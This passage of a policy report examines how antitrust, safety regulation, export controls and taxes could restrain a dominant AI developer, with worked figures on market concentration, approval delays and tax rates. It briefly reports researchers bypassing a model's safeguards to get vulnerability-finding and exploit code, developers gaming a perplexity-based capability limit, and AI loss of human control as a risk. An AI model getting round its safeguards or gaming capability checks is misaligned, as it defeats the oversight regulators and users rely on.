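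The FTC lost because Boasberg required it to show that Meta had monopoly power at the time of the ruling, not just years earlier. The FTC appealed in January 2026. If the rule stands, a company in a fast-changing market could lose its monopoly, or appear to lose it, before a court reaches a verdict. An AI company could cite the many new products in its market as evidence that it has no monopoly.

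American agencies have failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies, and trials of Amazon and Apple are still to come, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

### Stopping a merger before dominance exists

Blocking a merger is easier than undoing one. Companies must notify the American authorities of most large acquisitions and wait, usually for 30 days, before completing them. The authorities can then ask a court to stop the deal because of its likely effects, without having to prove that anyone has a monopoly.

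Antitrust authorities begin with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of firms' market shares. A merger between firms with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*, the difference between (*a* + *b*)² and *a*² + *b*². Under the 2023 merger guidelines, the authorities presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800.

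On Besanson's figures for businesses' use of models, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google alone bring the index above 2,000. If Google, with 20 percent, bought Anthropic, with 32 percent, the index would rise by 2 × 32 × 20, or 1,280 points, far above the threshold. Even if Anthropic bought a rival with a 2 percent share, the index would rise by 128 points, enough to trigger the presumption.

If Anthropic instead bought nobody but won customers until it had 60 percent, and everyone else shrank in proportion, the index for the same three companies would rise to about 3,950. That is a larger increase than the merger with Google would cause, but no authority would review it because there would be no deal.

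The index can also miss the importance of a small company with a promising future. Instagram had 13 employees and no revenue when Facebook agreed to buy it. If a leading AI company bought a laboratory with a new method but no customers, the index would not rise, so the authorities would need other evidence to block the purchase.

Large companies have also gained access to AI developers' staff and models without buying the developers outright. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection and licensed its models for about $650 million. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that this counted as a merger, but cleared it. Authorities can therefore review some of these arrangements, although they may hear of them only after the staff have moved.

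### What authorities have done about AI

Minority investments have been harder to challenge. In January 2024, the FTC began an inquiry into Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. A year later, it reported that the investors had gained rights to consultation and a share of revenue, and that the developers had agreed to spend much of the money on the investors' cloud services. The FTC warned that such terms could make it harder to switch cloud providers and could give investors sensitive information about rivals, but it did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

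The CMA examined the same partnerships and took no action, and a year or two later the developers were many times larger. The CMA found in September 2024 that it could not investigate Amazon's investment in Anthropic, partly because Anthropic's British revenue was too low. It also closed its reviews of Google's stake in Anthropic and Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI, because it did not think either investor had gained enough control.

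Nvidia has faced inquiries in several countries. French officials searched its local offices in 2023, and the American press reported in 2024 that the Justice Department was looking into its sales practices. Neither country had announced charges by the end of 2025. China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding in September 2025 that Nvidia had broken the conditions of an earlier acquisition, but the announcement came during a trade dispute with the United States and may have had as much to do with diplomacy as with competition.

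In September 2026 the FTC opened a new inquiry into possible consumer harm by OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026). *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agency demanded records on AI safety incidents from both companies the following month. This kind of inquiry can restrain a company's behaviour, but it does not address the company's size or market share.

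### Stricter duties in Europe

European law doesn't forbid dominance won by a better product either, but it demands more of a dominant company. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans the abuse of a dominant position. Courts generally presume dominance at a 50 percent market share, well below the share at which an American court would be confident of a monopoly. A dominant company has what the courts call a special responsibility not to let its conduct impair competition.

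Some conduct that is lawful in the United States is therefore risky in Europe. Article 102 covers unfairly high prices, although the European Commission seldom brings such cases. Article 102 can also oblige a company to deal with others. In February 2025, the EU's highest court held that a dominant company could be abusing its position if it denied an app access to a platform it had built for other developers to use, even if the app could survive without that access. A dominant AI developer that cut an application company off from its programming interface could face a similar argument. The Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue.

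Under the Digital Markets Act, in force since 2022, the Commission can regulate a company without proving dominance or abuse. The Act applies to "gatekeepers", which are large companies that run a service on the Act's list. A company normally qualifies if it has a market value of at least €75 billion and the service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business customers a year in the EU. Gatekeepers may not rank their own services above rivals' and must let users take their data elsewhere. Anthropic is easily valuable enough, but the original list, which includes search engines, operating systems and virtual assistants, has no category for AI models. A developer that sells mainly to businesses could also fall short of 45 million users.

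European authorities have already used competition law to protect AI companies' access to users. In late 2025, Meta changed its terms to keep rival general-purpose chatbots off WhatsApp. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the change in December, within about two months of the announcement. In February 2026, the European Commission told Meta it intended to impose a similar temporary order. The authorities could act before completing a full investigation because a chatbot company that lost its users might not survive that long.

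### How long a case takes

Most cases take far longer. The table shows how many years after the complaint the Google search case reached each stage, and how many times larger a company would have become by then at two growth rates. The first, 70 percent a year, is implied by Anthropic's expected revenue for 2028. The second, 2.4-fold a year, is the rate at which Anthropic was growing in the autumn of 2026.

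| Stage of the Google search case | Years since complaint | Size at 70 percent growth | Size at 2.4-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling that Google broke the law, August 2024 | 3.8 | 7 times | 28 times |
| Final judgment, December 2025 | 5.1 | 15 times | 89 times |
| Earliest date requested for the appeal hearing, December 2026 | 6.1 | 26 times | 216 times |

If Anthropic's value added rose 89-fold, the company would produce a little over 2 percent of world output, so a case as long as Google's would end well before Anthropic became dominant by output. But if its value added grew tenfold a year, Anthropic would produce half of world output after about three and a half years, before a court moving at the pace of the Google case had ruled on whether the company had broken the law.

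The table also understates how long enforcement takes, because it counts only from the complaint. Google had been signing the illegal contracts for more than a decade before the final judgment, and the FTC sued over Instagram eight years after the purchase. Disputes may also continue after a judgment. Google has since complained that enforcers are demanding measures beyond the court's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Europe's full procedure is no faster. In 2010 the Commission began investigating how Google ranked its own shopping service. It fined Google €2.4 billion in 2017 and won the last appeal in 2024.

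Slow courts matter less when rivals can catch up without their help. Open-weight models match closed ones within months, so an AI company could lose its lead several times during one lawsuit. Mehta and Boasberg both saw new competition as a reason for restraint, and they were right to if that competition continues. But if the leader's AI is speeding up its research and its rivals are falling further behind, each year of waiting makes the remedy harder to design. The OECD warns that intervening early in AI markets may hamper innovation, but that if regulators intervene late, concentration may already be entrenched.

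A company may also change its behaviour before a court orders it to. Nvidia abandoned its $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm in February 2022, two months after the FTC sued to stop it. Before Mehta decided on a remedy, Google told him it had removed the offending terms from its contracts. Microsoft gave up its non-voting seat on OpenAI's board in 2024 while authorities were examining the partnership. An investigation is costly and distracting, so lawyers advise companies to avoid conduct that might start one.

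The threat of antitrust enforcement is strongest against mergers, because a delay of a year or two can make a deal pointless. It is weaker against other conduct if companies expect to keep most of what they gained. The states made this argument about Google, saying it could still use the proceeds of its past conduct to buy future defaults, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Three failed attempts at a breakup are unlikely to have strengthened the threat. Even a fully credible threat deters only illegal conduct, so it gives a company no reason to stop selling a better model.

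### Cooperation on safety

Antitrust law can also discourage AI companies from working together to make their products safer. Its rules are stricter for agreements between companies than for companies acting alone, because competitors that agree to limit supply can gain market power without growing. For example, with a demand elasticity of 2, three equal competitors can raise their Lerner index from 0.17 to 0.5 by jointly cutting supply to the monopoly level.

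An agreement to delay dangerous models could look much like an agreement to limit supply. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists kinds of cooperation between developers, from testing one another's models and reporting accidents to pausing development when a model crosses a danger threshold. Joint testing carries little antitrust risk if the companies don't share prices or product plans. A joint pause carries much more, because customers have to wait for better products. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter useful cooperation, and proposes official guidance or legislation to protect such cooperation. In 2024 the American authorities withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

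The issue became public in September 2026, when Amodei called for antitrust permission for AI companies to coordinate a slower pace of development. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who said he was giving his personal opinion, responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration later described the companies' request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect themselves from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

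Within a week of Ferguson's remarks, a private lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of having already agreed to slow down, harming paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Even a weak claim of this kind can make lawyers cautious, because damages are tripled and each member of an illegal agreement can be liable for the whole loss.

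A joint slowdown would have mixed effects on dominance. If the leader stays four months ahead while everyone works at half speed, its lead in capability shrinks to two months of ordinary progress. But the companies would also have an excuse to discuss their plans, and could try to impose the same pace on newcomers. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes a different structure for safety talks. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. For instance, they can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan before they carry it out.

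The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether existing law can separate genuine safety work from collusion or whether companies need clearer guidance. The answer probably differs by activity, since a shared list of dangerous model behaviours is much easier to defend than a shared release date. A government that wants developers to slow down can also avoid the antitrust problem by ordering them all to do so, because companies that each obey the same legal requirement have not made an agreement.

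## Licensing, release approval and access rules

Antitrust law leaves a company free to sell a better product, but safety and security rules can block the sale whether or not the company has market power. They can delay a model's release or bar certain customers and countries from using it. Regulators of industries such as electricity can also set a company's prices and make it serve everyone. Some of these powers work much faster than a lawsuit. In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide the same day.

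### Transparency duties

The mildest rules make developers publish safety information. Three American states have passed such laws for frontier models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026 and is the only one in force as of December 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

The California and New York laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Davis Polk, a law firm. California, New York and Illinois all reserve their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing severe risks and report serious safety incidents. They have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York also requires a large developer to file a disclosure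 statement before it operates a frontier model there, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Illinois adds a yearly audit by an independent firm, but its audit and risk-plan requirements start only in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The fines are small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois also sets a separate maximum for later violations, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

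Anthropic took in about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, or $1 million in less than eight minutes and $3 million in about 23. OpenAI, which took in $10 billion that quarter according to The Next Web, needed about 13 minutes to take in $1 million and about 40 to take in $3 million. Fines for several violations can add up, but New York would have to impose 57 fines of $3 million to reach 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue for the quarter.

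A stronger reason for developers to comply is that they can't easily leave these states. Lawmakers estimate that the three make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine therefore calls their laws a de facto national standard.

A large developer loses few sales by publishing a safety plan, but it can lose more by taking the precautions in the plan. Anthropic keeps the data of Fable 5 users for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse, and it admits that the policy hurts it with customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists data retention among several possible reasons why Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. Anthropic adopted the policy voluntarily, and a law that required every developer to do the same would remove the disadvantage, at least against competitors the law covers.

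### Approval before release

An approval rule lets a regulator refuse a release. An aircraft maker, for example, can't put a new airliner into service until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. American law has no equivalent for AI models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary process for developers and the government to work together on releases (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

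That month, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding rules modelled on the FAA's. A qualified outside tester would examine each model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas. Amodei also wants safeguards against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism. Market share and profit would not be grounds for blocking a release, so a company whose models passed every test could keep growing.

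The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the framework that Anthropic published with the essay. The framework would apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either have over $500 million of AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Its compute threshold is a tenth of California's. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would reach it in 29 days and California's in 290. The framework also proposes a system for rating testers and assigning them to developers, so that developers can't pick the most lenient one.

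The effect of approval on a company's lead depends on how long its rivals have to wait. Suppose the leader finishes a model *L* months before a rival finishes an equally good one. If approval takes *A* months for the leader and *B* months for the rival, the leader has the market to itself for

*L* + *B* − *A* months.

If the leader is four months ahead of a rival and approval takes three months for each, the leader still has four months of sales before the rival enters the market, though they start three months later. If the rival is exempt from approval, the leader has only one month. But if the rival is a newcomer that takes six months to get through an unfamiliar process, the leader has seven.

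Delay also costs the leader money. Fable 5 may have brought in about $600 million in July, so delaying such a model by three months could cost up to $1.8 billion, less whatever customers spent on the company's older models while they waited. A much longer delay could make the model obsolete before its release. Amodei complains that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through regulators.

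A company waiting for approval to release a model may still be able to use it internally to speed up its own research. A release rule that does not cover internal use can therefore reduce the company's revenue while its lead in capability grows.

### Limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that developers agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

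Such limits could shrink a lead. If the leader has to wait at a limit for four months, a rival four months behind catches up, and the two then have to compete on price. But the first company to prove its safeguards could pass the limit alone, and the richest developer can spend the most on that proof. If companies set the limits by private agreement, they would also face the antitrust problems of any joint slowdown.

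The proposal needs a way to measure ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next,

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Developers can use scaling laws to estimate a model's perplexity before they train it, so a limit on perplexity could apply before anyone had built a dangerous system.

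Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A developer could game it by making a model less confident. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 80 percent, its perplexity is 1.25. Flattening the probabilities so that the correct token gets only 50 percent raises perplexity to 2, but the model still ranks the same token first.

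An inspector with full access to the model could detect that trick. Kaplan's other objection is harder to deal with. He argued that the measure would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at long tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A company could then stay within the limit while its models became far more capable.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

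Export law requires a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods or technology abroad, or shares certain technology with a foreigner inside the country. The Commerce Department used this law against Anthropic in 2026, around the time the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while only a few cybersecurity partners could use Mythos. On 12 June, the department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality at once, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

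The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that many weaker ones could do the same. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that applying the same standard to all frontier developers would essentially halt new releases. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law.

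The department relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also let the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in countries such as China and Russia. The letter went further and covered foreigners of every nationality.

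It was also doubtful whether using Fable counted as an export, because customers receive answers, not the model itself. Mayer Brown points out that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was even considering a bill to give the department power over remote access.

The department could argue that giving foreign developers access to a model is equivalent to transferring it, because they can distil a model from its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives a reason to doubt this. The regulations let a company in the United States give a foreigner a program's object code, the form that computers run, even though an expert may be able to work out the source code from it. If the possibility of recovering source code doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation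 is a weak reason to treat access to a model as one. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order on 23 June.

Negotiations ended the order a week later. On 26 June, the department allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. There were about 100 of them, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique. It blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, along with computing capacity to test them.

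OpenAI was also affected, and agreed to let the administration screen the users of its new model, according to *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026). For a few weeks, Anthropic and OpenAI were therefore seeking something close to a licence for their best models, although Congress had never passed a law requiring one.

The direct loss of revenue was probably small. Fable was unavailable for about 18 days. Even at July's estimated rate of $600 million a month, Anthropic could have lost at most about $360 million from Fable, and many customers could use its older models instead. Anthropic's run-rate revenue still rose by more than a third between May and the end of July.

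Investors had more reason to worry. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) left its central forecast of Anthropic's revenue unchanged during the ban. But it lowered its estimate of the chance of a share sale before 21 May 2027 from about 88 percent to 78 percent, and its pessimistic estimate of the company's value from $750 billion to $627 billion. FutureSearch expected most of this damage to disappear once the government lifted the order, but some to remain because investors now knew that officials could switch off the company's best product. Anthropic sold its shares in November at a much higher valuation.

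The order shows that the American government can stop a leading AI company's sales within hours, whereas the Google search case took almost four years to reach a ruling. A longer order covering all of Anthropic's models would have threatened the revenue that pays for its compute, but it would also have hurt many more customers, who would have pressed the government to reverse it. A court could still decide that the department lacks this power.

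### Price controls and duties to serve

Governments usually regulate prices where customers have no real alternative, as with water pipes and local power lines. None of the three state AI laws does so. Under the traditional method, a regulator lets a company collect revenue of

*R* = *C* + *rB*

where *C* is its running costs, *B* is the value of its assets and *r* is the permitted rate of return. If a company has running costs of $10 billion, assets of $20 billion and a permitted return of 8 percent, it may collect $11.6 billion. Its profit is then $1.6 billion, however much more its customers would have paid.

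Limiting a monopolist's return on capital could stop it from earning the profits that might make it dominant, but can also encourage waste. In 1962, the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that a company has a reason to invest too much if its permitted return is higher than its cost of capital. An AI company under such a rule would want to own more chips and data centres than it needed, leaving fewer for its rivals. The rule would also suit Anthropic badly at present, because Anthropic rents most of its compute. A regulator that counted only what the company owned would allow it almost no profit.

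A regulator can instead cap the price and lower the cap by a set percentage each year. The quality-adjusted price of AI has been halving about once a year, so the cap would have to fall by around 50 percent a year to make any difference. The regulator would also have to judge whether an expensive new model was better or just a way to avoid the cap.

A duty to serve requires a company to accept all customers on equal terms, as railways and telephone companies have long had to do. It could stop an AI developer from keeping its best model for its own applications or for favoured partners. The developer might sell more, but it would lose the chance to enter other industries with a model nobody else could use. Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a related duty to sell the models that developers use internally.

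A duty to serve does little without some control over price. If a developer sells its own coding application for $8 a task and charges competing applications $8 a task for the model alone, it serves everyone, but its competitors can't make a profit. The duty can also conflict with safety rules. Anthropic could not have served every customer equally in late June 2026, when the government allowed only about 100 organisations to use Mythos 5.

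### Do these rules protect the leaders?

The main criticism of safety regulation is that it helps the companies it is supposed to restrain. Much of the cost of compliance is the same for a large company as for a small one. If lawyers, testers and paperwork cost $10 million a year, that is 0.015 percent of revenue for a company with revenue of $68 billion, 2 percent for one with $500 million and 20 percent for one with $50 million. A leading company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule burdens its rivals more.

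The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and David Sacks accuse Amodei of using regulation in this way, especially through restrictions on open-weight models, according to iFeng's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a report by The Information. Bill Gurley, an investor with no stake in Anthropic, calls it the most aggressive case of regulatory capture he has seen. Brad Carson, who runs a political group that Anthropic funds, replies that the critics are mostly jealous. Neither side estimates what the rules would cost a new company.

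Privacy law provides better evidence. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied more than 27,000 websites when Europe's data protection regulation took effect in 2018. Within a week, the websites were using 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers for users in the EU. They were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent, and Google and Facebook gained share. Both changes had faded overall by the end of the year, but they lasted among advertising suppliers.

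Regulation can also hurt the leader. The order of June 2026 took Anthropic's best models off the market while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could find the same vulnerabilities, stayed on sale. The report behind the order came from Amazon, which has its own AI business and a stake in Anthropic. A regulator with wide discretion gives companies a reason to look for faults in one another's models.

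Supporters of the AI laws reply that size thresholds spare small companies. According to the California State Assembly, a frontier developer in California with revenue below $500 million only has to publish a simpler transparency report. This largely answers the criticism as it applies to the state laws. Even for a company just above the threshold, a $10 million compliance bill would be a nuisance but not much of a barrier, given what it already spends on compute.

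The reply is weaker for approval before release. Anthropic's framework would cover a start-up with no revenue if it spent more than $1 billion a year on research, and a company trying to catch up with the leaders may well have to spend that much. Open-weight developers above the thresholds would also be unable to recall a model once thousands of people had downloaded it, whereas Anthropic can withdraw a model or add a new classifier within weeks, as it did with Fable. A regulator might therefore refuse to approve an open-weight model when it would approve a closed one with the same abilities. That would protect the leaders from some of the competitors that now match them within months.

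## Taxes and public shareholdings

A government can take some of a company's earnings without restricting its sales of AI. Taxes leave the company less money to reinvest. A public equity stake (shares held by a government or public fund) gives the public some of the company's value.

### How a tax slows growth

Suppose a company earns a return *r* on its capital each year and reinvests all its profit. Without tax, it grows at rate *r*. If it pays a share *t* of its profit in tax, it grows at

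*g* = (1 − *t*)*r*

If a company earns a return of 50 percent a year, the American federal tax rate of 21 percent reduces its growth to 39.5 percent a year, and a rate of 80 percent reduces it to 10 percent. Growing a hundredfold then takes about 14 years at the lower rate and 48 years at the higher one, compared with 11 years without tax.

The formula greatly overstates the effect if the company can deduct the full cost of its investments from its taxable profit in the year it makes them. A company that earns $10 billion and spends it all on chips then has no taxable profit, so even at a tax rate of 80 percent it grows as fast as it would without tax. The state collects its share only when the company starts paying money out to its owners.

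Slower deductions hurt fast-growing companies most. If a company has to spread the cost of equipment evenly over five years, it deducts a fifth of this year's purchases and a fifth of the purchases from each of the previous four years. Those deductions equal 83 percent of this year's purchases if purchases grow by 10 percent a year, but only 52 percent if they grow by 50 percent a year. Ending immediate deductions would therefore slow a fast-growing company even if the tax rate stayed the same.

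Companies that make losses pay no tax on profit, and American law lets them use past losses to offset up to 80 percent of a later year's taxable income. A developer that lost $8 billion and then made $10 billion would pay 21 percent of $2 billion, or $420 million. OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, according to leaked accounts described by Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

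Much of the money AI companies spend comes from investors rather than profits. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round in May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). A 21 percent tax on its second-quarter operating profit would have come to about $205 million, or 0.3 percent of the amount raised. A high tax would still affect AI companies' spending indirectly, because investors pay less for a company's shares if they expect the state to take most of its future profits.

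### What American companies pay

American tax rules now come close to allowing immediate deduction. A law passed in July 2025 permanently lets companies deduct in the first year the full cost of qualifying equipment acquired after 19 January 2025, according to the Internal Revenue Service. Chips and servers qualify, but most buildings do not. Companies can also deduct domestic research costs immediately, which they previously had to spread over five years, according to Cadwalader's *CAMT Guidance Catches Up to R&D Relief*. A developer that rents compute to serve its customers could already deduct the rent as an ordinary business cost.

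A separate minimum tax of 15 percent applies to the profits that very large companies report to their shareholders. Congress created it to limit how much companies gain from tax deductions, but in February 2026 an IRS notice adjusted it for research costs. Companies can now claim a backlog of research deductions going back to 2022 with less risk of owing the minimum tax, according to The Star's *IRS grants tech, pharma a tax break boost* (2026).

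The effect is visible in the accounts of the largest companies that build AI. The figures in the table are from company filings, as compiled in *Corporate Tax Avoidance* by the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a think tank critical of corporate tax breaks.

| Company | US profit in 2025 | Federal income tax as a share of profit | Largest tax break listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $144.4 billion | 7.9 percent | Income from foreign sales, $3.9 billion |
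| Microsoft | $100.9 billion | 2.4 percent | Equipment, $12 billion |
| Amazon | $89.0 billion | 1.4 percent | Equipment, $6.5 billion |
| Meta | $79.4 billion | 3.6 percent | Research, $12.6 billion |

Together the four paid about 4.3 percent. The average for 706 profitable American companies was 10.4 percent, the lowest ITEP has found in more than forty years of such studies.

ITEP counts any shortfall from the 21 percent rate as avoided tax, although some of that tax is only postponed. A company that deducts the full cost of a chip this year cannot deduct any of it next year, so its tax bill rises when its investment slows. But postponement still helps a company on its way to dominance, because it leaves the company with the money while it is growing and needs it.

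### Other ways to take a share

Governments have several alternatives to an ordinary profits tax, which differ in what they take and how easily a company can escape them. Of these, only a shareholding can give the state a direct say in the company's decisions.

| Design | What the public receives | Main way to escape it | Effect on control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate income tax | A share of profit after deductions | Reinvest, or report the profit abroad | None |
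| Excess-profits tax | Most of the profit above a normal return | Increase deductible spending | None |
| Resource-rent tax | Most of the profit from a scarce resource | Move, if the resource can move | None from the tax itself |
| Tax on AI use | A fee per unit or a share of sales | Run open-weight models privately | None |
| Windfall clause | Donations once profits are enormous | Decline to sign | None |
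| Public equity stake | A share of the company's value | Move business to a company outside the scheme | Depends on voting rights |

An excess-profits tax falls on profit above a defined normal return. The United States introduced one in October 1940 and applied it to profits from the start of that year, so a legislature can tax much faster than a court can decide an antitrust case. The rate reached 90 percent in 1942 and 95 percent for 1944, although a ceiling limited a company's combined income tax and excess-profits tax to 80 percent of its income. Companies could calculate their normal profit from their earnings in 1936–39 or from the size of their capital.

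Suppose a government treats a 10 percent return on capital as normal, and taxes profit up to that level at 21 percent and profit above it at 90 percent. A company with a 50 percent return keeps 7.9 of the first 10 points and 4 of the other 40, so it can grow by 11.9 percent a year from its own profits. A rival with a 10 percent return can grow by 7.9 percent. The tax narrows the difference in their growth rates from 40 percentage points to 4.

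High tax rates also lower the after-tax cost of deductible spending. At a rate of 90 percent, a training run that costs $1 billion reduces the company's after-tax profit by only $100 million if the company can deduct the cost immediately. High wartime taxes gave companies a similar reason to spend freely on advertising. A developer that expected the tax to be temporary would want to do as much research as possible while the tax lasted and collect the profits afterwards, so a tax meant to slow research could speed it up.

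Norway taxes the profit from oil and gas at 78 percent in total. This doesn't drive companies away, partly because they can deduct investments immediately when calculating the special petroleum tax, and the state refunds the tax value of their losses. The state in effect pays most of the cost of a new well and takes most of the profit, so a well that was worth drilling before tax is still worth drilling after it. Because such a tax doesn't discourage investment, a government that copied it could collect a great deal from a leading AI company without slowing the company's growth.

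Oil is also easier to tax than AI, because a company can't move an oil field to another country. A data centre is almost as hard to move once it is built, but its owner can build the next one elsewhere.

### Taxing the use of AI

A tax on sales can be collected even when the company makes no profit. Fortune (April 2026) reports that an OpenAI policy paper from that month suggested considering "taxes related to automated labor", higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, and "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns".

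Customers may pay such a tax. For the leader with the $10 model, a tax of $1 a task on every developer works like a $1 rise in the price of compute, so customers pay all of it and the leader keeps its $2 margin. If the tax is instead 10 percent of sales, the rival must charge $1.11 to cover its $1 running cost. The leader then charges $3.11, and its margin falls to $1.80.

Ten percent of sales is a large amount for a company that is losing money. Anthropic would have owed about $1.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026, when it made an operating loss of $567 million. If it spent that much less on compute, and its revenue fell in proportion, revenue would grow 2.16-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, and would take 6 years instead of 5.3 to grow a hundredfold. Outside investors could make up the difference, at least for a while.

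Customers can avoid a tax on sales by running an open-weight model on their own computers, because no sale takes place. This would shift business away from the leading developers, which might suit a government worried about concentration. But the tax would raise less money, and it would not affect a company that used its best model internally.

Taxes on digital sales can also start trade disputes. In 2020, Britain introduced a 2 percent tax on the revenue of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces. Canada dropped a similar tax in June 2025, days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Countries that taxed sales of American AI would risk the same response.

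### Moving profits abroad

Multinational companies can reduce their tax by reporting profits where rates are low. An AI company could transfer the rights to its model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. Its sales offices elsewhere would pay the subsidiary royalties, which they could deduct from their taxable profits. Tax authorities require the royalty to match what unrelated companies would pay, but nobody sells exclusive rights to a leading model, so there is no market price to compare it with.

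The global minimum tax, which many countries introduced from 2024, is meant to make this less worthwhile. It applies to groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a subsidiary pays only 5 percent in one country, another country where the group operates can collect the further 10 percent needed to reach the 15 percent minimum.

The United States never adopted the global minimum tax. In January 2026, the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the rules that let one country tax a group's profits in another. A country can still apply a minimum tax to profits that an American group earns within its borders. The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, but it lets companies combine their profits and taxes across countries, so some profits taxed at very low rates can escape it when a company pays high taxes elsewhere.

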